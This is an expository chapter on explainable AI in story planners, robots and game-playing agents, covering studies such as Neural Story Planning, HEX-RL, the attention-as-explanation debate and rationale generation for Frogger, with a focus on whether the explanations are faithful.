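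### Asking a language model what an event requires

Ye, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Story Planning*, returned to planning backwards from an ending, but used a language model, GPT-J-6B, in place of the hand-written list of actions. Their program asks the model for up to six kinds of precondition:

- an item the character must have
- the place where the character must be
- the state the item must be in
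- how the event became possible
- an earlier interaction between two characters
- a reason for the event

For each precondition, the program prompts the model for an event that would bring it about, or uses the precondition itself if it already describes an event. It records a causal link and repeats the process for the new event. If an earlier prompt produced a similar precondition, the program reuses the event that satisfied it. Each prompt includes seven worked examples to show the model what kind of answer to give.

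Given the ending "Sally shot John", the program had Sally walk to a store, buy a gun, drive home and load it. John drove home and then to Sally's house, where they argued and she shot him. Sally loaded the gun because it had to be loaded before she could shoot John. A program can find that reason in the links, just as it can with an older planner.

But the program doesn't keep track of facts that an event makes false. In the tower story, a planner put the killing last because the king couldn't lock anyone up afterward. When two events don't depend on each other, Ye and colleagues' program instead orders them by a fixed preference among the kinds of precondition they satisfy. The researchers defend this partly by arguing that readers tolerate gaps and can fill them in.

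Ye and colleagues generated a plot for each of 50 titles. To evaluate the plots, they prompted another language model, GPT-3, to identify which earlier action, if any, had enabled each event. The score is the percentage of events for which GPT-3 output an enabling action.

| Source of the plots | Events with an enabling action, according to GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Neural Story Planning | 85.71% |
| Human-written stories | 85.39% |
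| A model trained on stories and commonsense data | 76.65% |
| C2PO | 75.11% |
| GPT-J-6B writing the whole story | 71.43% |
| A plan-write-revise system | 67.70% |

No people took part, and GPT-3, which acted as the judge, was fairly unreliable. When the researchers replaced events in human-written stories with events from other stories, GPT-3 correctly answered "none" only 71% of the time. Its overall accuracy on this check was 78.20%. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that their planner is better than human writers, who leave out enabling events that readers would find obvious. The score also doesn't measure whether GPT-3's answer matched the link that the planner had recorded, so we can't use it to judge whether the recorded explanations were correct.

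### When the precondition is wrong

Ye and colleagues call their links hard causal links, in contrast to C2PO's soft ones, because each includes an explicit condition. But a language model generates that condition, and it may be wrong. We can test a link by asking whether the event could have happened without the condition. Sally could not have shot John without a loaded gun, so that link holds. But she could have shot him without an argument, which is only a common reason for violence. The plan uses the same kind of arrow for both, so an explanation built from it would present both as requirements.

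The model's guess can also be plainly false. Suppose it proposed that a king must wear his crown to lock a tower. The planner would add a scene in which he fetches the crown, and the system would explain that he needed it to lock the tower. This would accurately describe why the planner added the scene, but locking a tower doesn't require a crown. General rules can be false too. One model trained on GLUCOSE produced a rule that cooking food causes some people to be turned away.

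The links do not show where a false precondition came from. Ye and colleagues found that, when they asked what John needs to clean a table, GPT-J preferred "nothing" to "cleaning cloth" because it had met the word "nothing" more often in training. To correct for this, they divided the probability of an answer y given the sentence x by its probability without the sentence:

P(y | x, domain) / P(y | domain)

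An answer that is common everywhere then loses its advantage. But if one still gets into the plan, it looks the same as a precondition based on sound knowledge.

A developer can at least save the prompt, the rejected answers and their probabilities with each link. This record would show which answers the program had to choose from. An editor could also remove a suspect precondition and run the planner again to see which events disappear. The record would not explain why the model gave those probabilities. A developer could ask the model, but its explanation may be no more faithful than the reasons language models write for other answers.

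### The surrounding story also affects the model

A model's answer can depend partly on the rest of the story. Ye and colleagues included later plot events in some prompts and note that this biases the model towards reusing locations. The model could therefore set the argument at Sally's house because the prompt had already mentioned the house.

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) measured how much a story can influence language-model agents when the decisions they face stay the same. They built three investigation games with the same four stages and the same four types of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The agent investigates a disease outbreak in one game, a computer fault in another, and a diamond theft in a mansion in the third. Three language models played seven scenarios of each game under ten personas,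 such as a methodical reader or a sociable learner. The researchers ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in agents' reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mansion. Reading was associated with success in the computer game, but talking in the disease game and testing in the mansion were each associated with failure in two of the three models, which suggests that these habits were not all sensible adaptations to the story.

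The computer game had five characters to talk to and the others had seven, which could account for some of the difference in talking. The number of characters cannot explain why agents talked more in the disease game than in the mansion, where there were also seven. Follow-up experiments with GPT-4o also support the researchers' interpretation. The researchers predicted that a new game set in a kitchen would produce more talking than the average of the original three, and it did (21.3% of actions against 17.7%). When they replaced the action names with codes such as ACTION_BETA, the share of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%, so the word "talk" had not prompted the talking.

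Personas had a more stable effect across games when their descriptions named concrete actions. Wang and colleagues rewrote the sociable persona without words such as "conversation" and "discussion" but kept its general character. The persona's consistency across games, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

If a user asked an agent with the sociable persona why it spent so long interviewing people about the outbreak, it could plausibly answer, "Because I prefer to learn through conversation." That would match the agent's instructions but leave out the influence of the medical setting, which the user has no reason to suspect. The study's results are averages over many sessions, so they cannot establish what caused one particular interview. The study also measured actions rather than proposed preconditions, and its models (LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) are no longer among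 the strongest. The results still give developers a good reason to test whether a model proposes the same preconditions when the setting changes but the event doesn't.

### Where the older planners stand

Ideas from these systems remain in use even where language models write the stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) surveys the wider field. Wang and Kreminski turned three classic planning problems, including Riedl and Young's Aladdin story, into tests for language models and used a logic program to check each plan automatically. In the simplest problem, a secret agent has to collect the right items and reach his target, so only causes matter. The Aladdin problem also requires every action to have a motive. In the third, a Western, the characters' plans must conflict.

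| Model | Secret agent | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| o1 | 30 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Claude 3.7 | 30 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Most of o1's failed Aladdin plans were causally sound but gave characters no valid motive. In one, Aladdin killed the dragon because it threatened him, then took the lamp and cast a spell for no reason the plot had established. The model often supplied motives from outside the plan, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Such motives are a particular problem for explanation because they can sound natural to a reader even though nothing in the story supports them.

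A plan can also pass the formal check but still be a poor explanation. In one version of the Western, a parent took medicine from a child to heal the child with it. This satisfied the definition of conflict because the child wanted to keep the medicine for the same purpose.

Newer models may well do better on these problems. In 2025, conventional planners were still much faster. One called Glaive solved the original Aladdin problem in 0.06 seconds, while o1 took about 100 seconds per attempt and failed more than half the time. Wang and Kreminski preferred conventional planners for games that must plan while someone is playing. The main drawback of these planners, which Riedl and Young had also faced, was that somebody has to write the rules of the story world.

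Combining the two approaches can help. GPT-4o solved the secret agent problem 29 times out of 30, up from 13, when the logic program simulated each action and reported any error before the model chose the next one. That check used hand-written rules, but Wang and Kreminski also cite 2023 work by Kelly and colleagues in which a language model writes the rules and a conventional planner uses them to build the plot. The model can still write a false rule, but an editor can read the rules and correct any errors before the planner uses them.

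## Building an agent that names the facts and rules behind its actions

A story planner can look up why an event is in its plot because somebody wrote down what every action requires. Some robots also plan from written rules and can look up their reasons the same way. But a robot's rules describe a real room, and many of them are only usually true there.

### Conclusions that hold until an exception appears

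The care agency's tablet robot would never set off if it first had to prove that nothing was in its way. Its designers could instead give it a default, which is a conclusion it holds until it learns of an exception. In Answer Set Prolog, a programming language suited to this kind of reasoning, a default about the hall might read:

clear(hall) ← not ¬clear(hall)

The robot believes ¬clear(hall) when it believes that something is blocking the hall, while "not" requires only that the robot lack the belief that follows it. The robot therefore concludes that the hall is clear unless it believes the opposite. When its camera detects a laundry basket, it adds ¬clear(hall) to its beliefs and drops the conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

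A robot that assumes the hall is clear will set off in the same way as one that has checked. If it later says it went that way "because the hall was clear", it hides the assumption. A faithful explanation would say that it had no sign of an obstacle. An incident investigator needs to know whether the robot looked, because a better camera is the fix if it looked and missed an obstacle, but a robot that assumed too much needs a rule about when to look.

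### Tracing a decision back to its causes

In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota and Sridharan (2020) use this kind of logic to answer questions about a two-armed robot that stacks objects on a table. The robot's rules, or axioms, are short. Putting one object on another causes the first to be on the second. If one object is below another, the second is above the first. A robot cannot pick up an object that is below another.

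To explain a belief, the program finds the axioms that have it as their conclusion and keeps those whose conditions the robot also believes. It repeats this for each condition until it finds no more supporting axioms. The result is a tree with the original belief at its root.

In one example the robot has to put a red cube on an orange one, and somebody asks afterwards why it didn't pick up the purple cube at step 3. One path through the tree runs:

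1. The robot could not pick up the purple cube, because the purple cube was below the blue one.
2. The purple cube was below the blue one because the blue one was above it.
3. The blue cube was above the purple one because it was on it.
4. The blue cube was on the purple one because the robot had put it there at step 2.

In another branch, the blue cube is above the purple one because the purple one is below it. Each step follows from an axiom, but the reasoning is circular and explains nothing. The useful path ends in something the robot did.

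To explain an action the robot did take, the program searches the robot's later actions for one that some condition would have prevented at the time. Suppose the robot wants an orange block that is under a blue one, and somebody asks why it picked up the blue block first. The program finds that the robot could not have picked up the orange block with the blue one on top of it, so it answers that lifting the blue block removed this obstacle. The answer amounts to a causal link, although the program works it out from the axioms only when somebody asks.

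The robot can also learn axioms. If an action has an unexpected result, the robot simulates the action from different starting points and builds a decision tree of the conditions under which that result occurs. It then turns reliable branches of the tree into new axioms. Mota and Sridharan tested how much the learned axioms improved the robot's answers, using 20 arrangements of real objects, five goals for each arrangement and four questions about each plan. They compared the facts in each answer with those in an expected answer that they had produced partly by hand. In the table, precision is the share of the facts the robot gave that were in the expected answer, and recall is the share of the facts in the expected answer that the robot gave.

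| Question | Precision without learned axioms | Precision with them | Recall without learned axioms | Recall with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was your plan? | 74.94% | 100% | 63.25% | 100% |
| Why did you do X? | 72.22% | 94.00% | 65.00% | 94.00% |
| Why didn't you do X? | 100% | 95.92% | 68.89% | 100% |
| Why do you believe Y? | 95.74% | 100% | 95.74% | 100% |

Precision on "why didn't you?" questions, the only figure to fall, dropped because some answers included irrelevant facts. Learned axioms can also contain irrelevant conditions. According to one, a robot that puts an object down is no longer holding it, provided that it was not holding some other object. An answer based on this axiom would accurately describe the robot's reasoning but mislead a listener about the world, as would an answer from a planner that believed a king needs his crown to lock a tower.

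No listeners took part in these tests, so the figures show only that the robot gave the facts the researchers expected. The answers also sound more certain than they should. When the robot's vision system assigns something a high probability, the program records it as definitely true. The robot can then say that it saw one block below another, although it gets about 15% of such spatial relations wrong. A developer could store the original probability beside each fact so that an investigator can see which steps were uncertain.

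### Why the robot did not steal the watch

An axiom about blocks describes what a robot can do, while other rules cover what it is allowed to do. A robot that follows these other rules has to explain why it refused to do something it could have done. Riedl's pharmacy robot, which stole the medicine, had no such rule. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that has one.

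This robot is in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its user wants both, and the robot can afford only one. Its two rules are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time in which G means "always" and F means "eventually":

- ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- ⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The G rule forbids the robot to leave while holding anything it has not bought. The F rule requires it to leave holding everything. The ⟨o⟩ at the front means that the cost of breaking a rule is the number of objects for which the robot breaks it. The G rule also has higher priority, so no number of extra items can justify a theft. The robot compares its options by these costs:

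| Course of action | Items stolen (higher priority) | Items left behind (lower priority) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one item and walk out with both | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys the glasses. When the user asks a "why" question, the program first checks whether the question is based on a mistake. If the user asks why the robot bought nothing, it replies that it bought the glasses. The program then checks whether any other outcome was possible. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it answers that it could not have done so. If there was an alternative, the program constructs one and compares its cost with the cost of what the robot did.

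When the user asks the robot why it didn't leave with everything, it answers that it could have, but that it would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have done this and which rules it would have broken. The robot describes buying the watch and walking out with the glasses unpaid for, and says that this is worse than leaving the watch behind. These answers compare what the robot did with a specific alternative, which Miller found people usually want from an explanation.

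When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. If pressed, it describes buying the watch instead. It had no reason to prefer either one. A person in its place might have made up a reason, and a system trained on people's explanations might learn to do the same.

Kasenberg and colleagues asked 89 people to rate transcripts of such conversations. Some transcripts contained the robot's full answers, some gave vague answers, such as "the alternative would have broken more important rules", and others stated the logical formulas almost word for word. People who read the full answers agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot was saying and how it made decisions. They also trusted it more to obey norms than people who read the formulas did (p = 0.004), but the difference in trust between the full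 and vague answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The participants only reported whether they understood how the robot made decisions. Nobody asked them to predict what it would do in another shop, so the study doesn't show that they were right. The method also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that the robot knows all the outcomes, and that it has found the best course of action. In a real shop the card payment could fail, and the program would have to compare many possible sequences of events. Kasenberg and colleagues leave that problem unsolved, and their translation into English covers only fairly simple formulas.

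### Matching the explanation to the listener

Answers made of axioms and temporal logic suit a programmer better than a resident. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) propose explaining the same run at three levels of detail. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires, which are goals it would like to reach, and intentions, which are the goals it has committed to and is carrying out.

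The table shows how the tablet robot's detour might look at each level (the entries are invented).

| Level | Listener | What the explanation could say |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | A new belief triggered plan 12, which suspended intention 7 |
| Design | Designer | The robot believed the hall was blocked, so it formed an intention to go through the kitchen |
| Domain | Resident or other user | The robot was bringing the evening tablets and went around the laundry basket |

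All three accounts start from the same log. A mapping function turns events at one level into events at the level above, and an explanation function links each event to the events that caused it. At the prototype's implementation level, the explanation function attributes an event to the nearest goal connected with the same intention. This is easy to compute, but the nearest goal may not be what an investigator needs. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that the effects of an error can appear many steps after it happened.

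The prototype covers the implementation and design levels. Yan and colleagues leave the domain level, which is for ordinary users, to future work, and they report no trials with any of the three groups. They suggest that the framework could also fit agents built on language models if developers add a layer that describes the agents' behavior in terms of beliefs and goals. These descriptions would need the same checks as any other explanation, because a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to those beliefs.

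### A game-playing agent with readable facts

HEX-RL, a game-playing agent built by Peng and colleagues, falls between a planner and an ordinary neural network. People can read its knowledge graph, but a neural network chooses its actions. The explanation therefore has to identify which stored facts influenced the network's choice.

The program builds the graph by asking questions about the game's text after each move, such as "What am I carrying?" A language model that Peng and colleagues trained on questions about text games finds the answers. If the answer is "key", the program adds the triple ⟨player, has, key⟩, taking the relation from the question. It then sorts the triples into four sub-graphs, each with a sentence template.

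| Sub-graph | Example of a triple | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes of objects | ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩ | Egg is interactable |
| What the player has | ⟨player, has, key⟩ | I have key |
| Objects nearby | ⟨egg, in, forest⟩ | Egg is in forest |
| Locations and other facts | ⟨forest, north, house⟩ | Forest is in the north of house |

The graph also limits what the agent can type. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020) show why some limit is necessary in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*. Zork recognizes 697 words and needs commands of up to five words, which allows about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ commands at every step. Their agent fills the blanks in 237 command templates, such as "put _ in _", but this still leaves about 115 million commands. They therefore added a mask that mostly restricts the blanks to objects in the graph. HEX-RL has a similar mask. If the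 agent never tried to take an object, a developer can check whether the object was missing from the graph, which would explain why.

For the actions the agent does take, HEX-RL relies on attention, a part of the network that gives every item a weight and passes on the weighted sum. In simplified form, the network chooses an action from

v = q + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₃g₃ + α₄g₄

where g₁ to g₄ represent the four sub-graphs and α₁ to α₄ are the attention weights on their contents. The term q combines the game's text with the graph as a whole. HEX-RL takes the items with the highest weights, looks up their triples and turns them into sentences with the templates.

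In a game set in a library, the agent uses a key to open a door, and the explanation is that it has the key and can interact with it. When it takes a jewelled egg in Zork, the explanation is "egg is interactable". This explains why the agent could take the egg, but not why it did. The explanations are worst when the reason for an action is not the kind of fact the graph stores. For example, when the agent goes west in the library game, the only explanation is that it is in the rare books room.

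### Explaining a whole run

HEX-RL explains why an early action mattered later by comparing 300 saved games played by the trained agent. It works backwards from the goal and uses three filters to choose the steps worth mentioning.

The first filter estimates how often an earlier step A occurs in runs that contain a later step B:

P(A | B) = (runs containing both A and B) / (runs containing B)

If the result is above 0.5, B becomes a candidate reason for A. In Peng and colleagues' example, the agent must take the egg before opening it.

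Suppose that 80 of the 300 runs contain "open egg" (these counts are invented). "Take egg" occurs in all 80, so it scores 80/80 = 1. "Go north" occurs in 76, so it scores 76/80 = 0.95. Both pass easily, but going north cannot be a requirement, because in four runs the agent opened the egg without doing so. The agent usually goes north because a trained policy tends to repeat the same actions. If it had gone north in all 80 runs, both actions would have scored 1.

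The filter can also reject necessary steps. Peng and colleagues found that it performs poorly when many paths lead to the same place. In Zork, for instance, the player can reach the window behind the house in several ways. If the agent uses three separate routes equally often, steps found on only one route score about 0.33, and the filter discards them all, although the agent had to take one of the routes. In the researchers' example of this failure, the explanation for opening the window contained only the final step, opening it.

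A developer could run an experiment to find out which of the agent's actions the game requires and which are only habits. For example, the developer could return a text game to an earlier point, prevent the agent from going north and see whether it can still open the egg. Counting what happens in three hundred runs of undisturbed play can't settle the question.

The second filter uses CALM, a language model trained on transcripts of people playing text games. The program gives CALM the situation and action at step A and the situation at step B. If CALM then proposes the action the agent took at B, the filter keeps the pair. Peng and colleagues hoped that this would make the explanations more natural, and it may. But the filter selects steps that fit how people play, and the agent being explained may play differently. A developer would especially want to know about an odd step that decided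 the game, and this filter could remove it.

The third filter keeps a pair of steps if they involve the same object or happen in the same place. It also keeps steps that earned points or that the network rated as especially good or bad for its future score. "Go north" and "open egg" don't mention the same object, so this filter might remove the habit, but the habit could still pass by meeting one of the other conditions.

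In one published example from the library game, the agent's goal is to take a book from the rare books room. It unlocks the door with a key, goes to the computer room, returns, opens the door, goes in and takes the book. The filtered explanation rightly leaves out the detour, but it also leaves out the key. It begins with a door that is "unlocked but shut", so a reader would never learn that the agent had needed to unlock it.

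### How well it plays and what people thought

Peng and colleagues wanted to show that an agent could explain itself without playing worse. They compared HEX-RL with four other agents on nine games and averaged each agent's share of the available points across the games.

| Agent | Average in final tests | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM-A2C, which uses no graph | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| SHA-KG | 27.2% | 33.1% |
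| KG-A2C, the agent of Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| HEX-RL | 28.2% | 35.8% |
| Q*BERT | 30.8% | 34.9% |

HEX-RL had the highest maximum scores but came second to Q*BERT on average. The HEX-RL figures here are for a version that also earned a reward for discovering new facts. Q*BERT, from *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, builds its graph in much the same way but lacks the attention over sub-graphs that HEX-RL uses for its explanations. Adding explanations reduced performance only slightly, if at all. But none of these agents got far in the harder games. HEX-RL averaged 30.2 of Zork's 350 points, and every agent scored 1 out of 300 in Deephome.

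These results are from 2021 and cover agents that practised each game for 100,000 steps. By 2026 general-purpose chatbots were playing Zork too, but Gerrits's trials are too small for a reliable comparison with the averages above. They do show that the problem of explanation has changed. A chatbot gives a fluent reason for every move without anyone having to build a graph, but there is no list of stored facts to check that reason against.

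Peng and colleagues tested the explanations of single moves on 40 people, most of whom did not know the games. Each person saw ten pairs of explanations, each pair explaining a single action. One explanation came from the graph, and the other was a piece of the game's text selected by a different attention component. Using questions similar to those in earlier work on rationales, the researchers asked which explanation gave more confidence in the choice, sounded more like human thinking and made the choice easier to understand.

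People preferred the graph explanations on all three questions. The margin was smallest for human-like thinking, because participants found the graph sentences robotic, though they often found the alternative incoherent. Answers to the three questions were also correlated, with a correlation of 0.89 between sounding human and being easy to understand, so participants may mostly have been reporting one general impression.

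Another group read whole games and rated the accounts on a scale from 1 to 5. The filtered accounts did significantly better than step-by-step explanations on one question, whether the reader could see why the agent took this sequence of actions given its goal. The two did not clearly differ on the other questions, including readability and confidence. Many participants said the shorter account made the agent's goals easier to follow.

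Peng and colleagues then tested the filters with 30 people for each comparison. Adding CALM to the probability filter improved confidence and understanding but did not significantly improve how human the explanation sounded, although a model of human players might have been expected to help most there. Adding the filter for shared objects and places improved all three ratings.

None of these studies tested whether the facts in an explanation had influenced the agent. A filter that removed the true cause and left a neater explanation could have received the same ratings. The faithfulness of the explanations depends on whether attention weights show what a network used, and researchers were already debating this when Peng and colleagues built HEX-RL.

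### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights generally do not explain a network's predictions. They mostly studied networks that read a text in both directions and use attention to combine what they have read into a prediction. One network classified a film review as negative, with most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction the same, so the original weights do not show that "waste" decided the prediction.

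They looked for this pattern in tasks ranging from film reviews to hospital records. They reasoned that if attention shows what matters, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is missing. The agreement was weak. For film reviews, the rank correlation with a measure based on the network's gradients was about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

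They also changed the attention weights directly. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output, and a deliberate search often found very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. There were exceptions, such as when a network found that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then did change the result, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

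In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that nobody had shown that a trained network would produce those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so we should expect many combinations of weights to give the same answer. They also argued that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding another doesn't make the first false.

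They proposed their own tests, including one for whether the network needs attention at all. They set all the attention weights equal, and on a task of sorting news articles the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The weights are worthless as an explanation for that task, since the network does almost as well without them. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped somewhat.

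Another test gives the weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the weights mark words that matter, this network should do better with them than with equal weights. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with equal ones.

In a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. The new networks matched the original predictions closely, though their attention usually differed less than in the earlier search. But the simpler network's diabetes score was only 0.503 when it used the new networks' attention weights, which showed that they lacked some information about the words that the original weights had captured.

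The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants the one true explanation of a decision. Jain and Wallace accept that the measures they compared attention with are not ground truth, and that several explanations may hold at once. Later findings also depend on the task. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites evidence that attention can reliably explain how the language model BERT handles syntactic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech. It seems best to treat attention weights as a hypothesis about what the network used, and to test that hypothesis on the network in question.

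### Checking the facts HEX-RL names

HEX-RL's attention weights may not fully explain the agent's actions. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention misleads when a network has already mixed its inputs together, because a weight on one word may then reflect information from its neighbours. HEX-RL's network mixes each item in the graph with the items linked to it, so a high weight on the egg could partly reflect the nest it lies in. In addition, the term q in the formula for v contains the game's text and the full graph, and it reaches the decision without passing through the attention over sub-graphs. The agent could therefore take the egg because of a phrase in the room's description while the explanation names a triple.

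Q*BERT, which lacks the attention that HEX-RL uses to explain its moves, scored slightly higher on average. This proves little because the two agents differ in other ways, but it makes the equal-weights test the obvious first test to run. A developer would set the weights over the sub-graphs to be equal, retrain the agent and check whether it still plays as well. If it does, there is no reason to believe that the learned weights explain its moves.

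To test a single explanation, the developer has to remove the fact it names from the sub-graphs that receive attention, while leaving the mask unchanged. Suppose the explanation for "take egg" is that the egg is interactable. Deleting the egg from the whole graph would almost certainly change the agent's action, but this wouldn't test the explanation, because the mask would then stop the agent from typing the word "egg". If the agent acts differently when the egg is removed only from those sub-graphs, the fact made a difference to its choice. If it still takes the egg, it did not need the fact in that form, though it may have found the same information in the text.

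## Training an agent to give reasons the way people do

People found HEX-RL's template sentences robotic, but a program can learn to write more natural ones from people. Researchers record players explaining their own moves in a game, then train a network to write similar rationales for an agent's moves.

### Explanation as translation

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, tried this with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then jump from log to log across a river. They treated explanation as translation, using a neural network to turn a description of the game and the agent's move into an English sentence. The network's encoder turns the description into a list of numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to write the sentence word by word.

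To create training examples for the network, the researchers had twelve players think aloud as they played and then match their transcribed remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that could generate many similar sentences. Each sentence's reason depended on the move and the state of the game before and after it. Because the researchers trained the network on the grammar's sentences, they had a correct answer to compare with each sentence the network wrote.

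On moves held back from training, the network's sentence matched the correct rule between 68.7% and 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored at most 20.4%, so the network had learned when each kind of reason applied. But the rules came from human players, so a reason counted as correct if a player would have given it, even if it wasn't why the agent moved.

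The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. Participants watched three robots that moved identically and differed only in what they said or displayed. One gave rationales, another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the numbers it used to score its options. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationales and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers. One participant said the first robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

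### Recording people while they play

Writing the grammar took a lot of work, as Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, point out. They replaced it with a way to collect explanations directly from players, which Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, describe in full:

1. The player makes a move. The game pauses for ten seconds and the microphone turns on.
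2. The player says why they made the move. Software transcribes the answer, and the player can correct the text. A button lets players reuse their last explanation when they repeat a move.
3. After the game, the player watches a replay and can revise the explanation for each move.
4. The program stores each explanation with the move and the state of the game at that moment.

Sixty players spent an average of about 36 minutes each and produced more than 2,000 samples. The researchers then trained an encoder-decoder network on them. Its input is a sequence of symbols for what is on the board, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.

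The researchers built two versions. The focused version receives only a 7 × 7 window of squares around the frog. They had found that an agent could learn to play well with a limited view, so they gave this version about as much of the board as such an agent needs. The complete version receives the whole board, but during training they replaced each square with a meaningless value 20% of the time, which made it harder for the network to rely on coincidences in a small set of examples.

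When the frog jumps backwards, the focused version generates the explanation "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." The complete version's explanation is that "the middle log was not going to come in time" and that it needs to wait until the "laws" are aligned before it jumps across all three.

The transcription software presumably wrote "laws" for "logs", and the player missed the error. The researchers had designed the procedure so that nobody would need to clean the data by hand. The mistake may not have done much harm, since some participants in the first study below thought spelling errors made a rationale more likely to have come from a person.

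### What people thought of the rationales

In the first study, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing one Frogger move with three rationales: one generated by the network, one random explanation from the players' recordings, and the recorded explanation that three researchers agreed was best for that move. Half the participants saw generated rationales from the focused version and half from the complete version.

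Participants rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale:

- The rationale made them confident that the character could do its task.
- It looked as if a human had made it.
- It adequately justified the move.
- It helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both versions of the network scored significantly higher than the random explanations on all four measures, and the best human explanations scored higher still. Random explanations are a low baseline, as Ehsan and colleagues accept, because one may mention a log when the frog is on the road. Beating them mainly shows that the network's sentences are not nonsense.

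The complete version received higher ratings than the focused one, but different people had rated each version. The same human explanations also received lower ratings when they appeared beside the complete version's, so participants seem to have judged the three rationales against each other. The second study therefore showed both versions to the same 65 people and asked them to choose.

| Question | Preferred the focused version | Preferred the complete version |
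|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a companion robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from one that had done something unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Participants said the complete version gave more detail and seemed to plan ahead. Some preferred the focused version because it was easier to follow, and one thought that taking one step at a time would make it easier to find what had gone wrong.

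Participants in this study imagined a robot making a mistake and chose which of two styles of explanation they would want from it. Their answers can help someone decide how long a rationale should be, but they don't show that either style would help anyone find a real fault.

### The same sentence for different policies

The network produces a sentence *g*(*s*, *a*) from the state *s* and the action *a*, without using the policy. If two agents with different policies, π₁ and π₂, both move right in the same state, so that π₁(*s*) = π₂(*s*) = *a*, the network receives the same input and produces the same rationale for both.

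For example, one agent might move right because it has learned to avoid trucks. Another might move right only because doing so from that square usually led to a reward in training, and it would still go right if a truck were there. The network could explain both moves by saying that the path on the right was clear. Even if the path was clear, that would be the wrong explanation for the second agent, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect that agent to avoid trucks.

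If the agent sees only the squares near the frog, the complete version can also mention a log that the agent could not have seen, because its rationales are based on the whole board. The extra information that made people prefer these rationales creates more ways for them to be unfaithful.

Neither study could have detected these problems. Georgia Tech said in its 2019 announcement that participants watched the AI agent play, but Ehsan and colleagues write in their paper that the moves came from human players. The researchers fed those moves to the network and asked participants to rate the rationales it produced, so there was no agent policy for the rationales to describe. For the fourth statement, participants rated whether a rationale helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did". High ratings on it can only mean that the rationales seemed to explain the moves.

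Ehsan and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process", and softened this to "do not necessarily reveal" it in their 2019 paper. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, also told Communications of the ACM that the rationales don't attempt to explain how the agent decides. But Ehsan and colleagues add in both papers that rationales provide insight into why an agent made a decision, and it is hard to see how they could when the policy contributes only the action.

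*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation (2026)* makes a similar objection about language models. It argues that a model that attaches convincing psychological language to a choice should get credit for writing a rationale, but not for explaining the decision. The rationale can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses or communicating a possible reason.

### When a rationale is enough

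Ehsan and colleagues' main defence is that rationales serve a different purpose. People who work alongside an agent need a quick answer in ordinary language, and a rationale gives up accuracy about the decision process in return for speed. The researchers say that where someone needs a deeper or more technical explanation, a rationale may need others beside it. They also chose the word "rationale" over "rationalization", partly because the latter suggests making excuses. (The older word did at least warn people what they were getting.)

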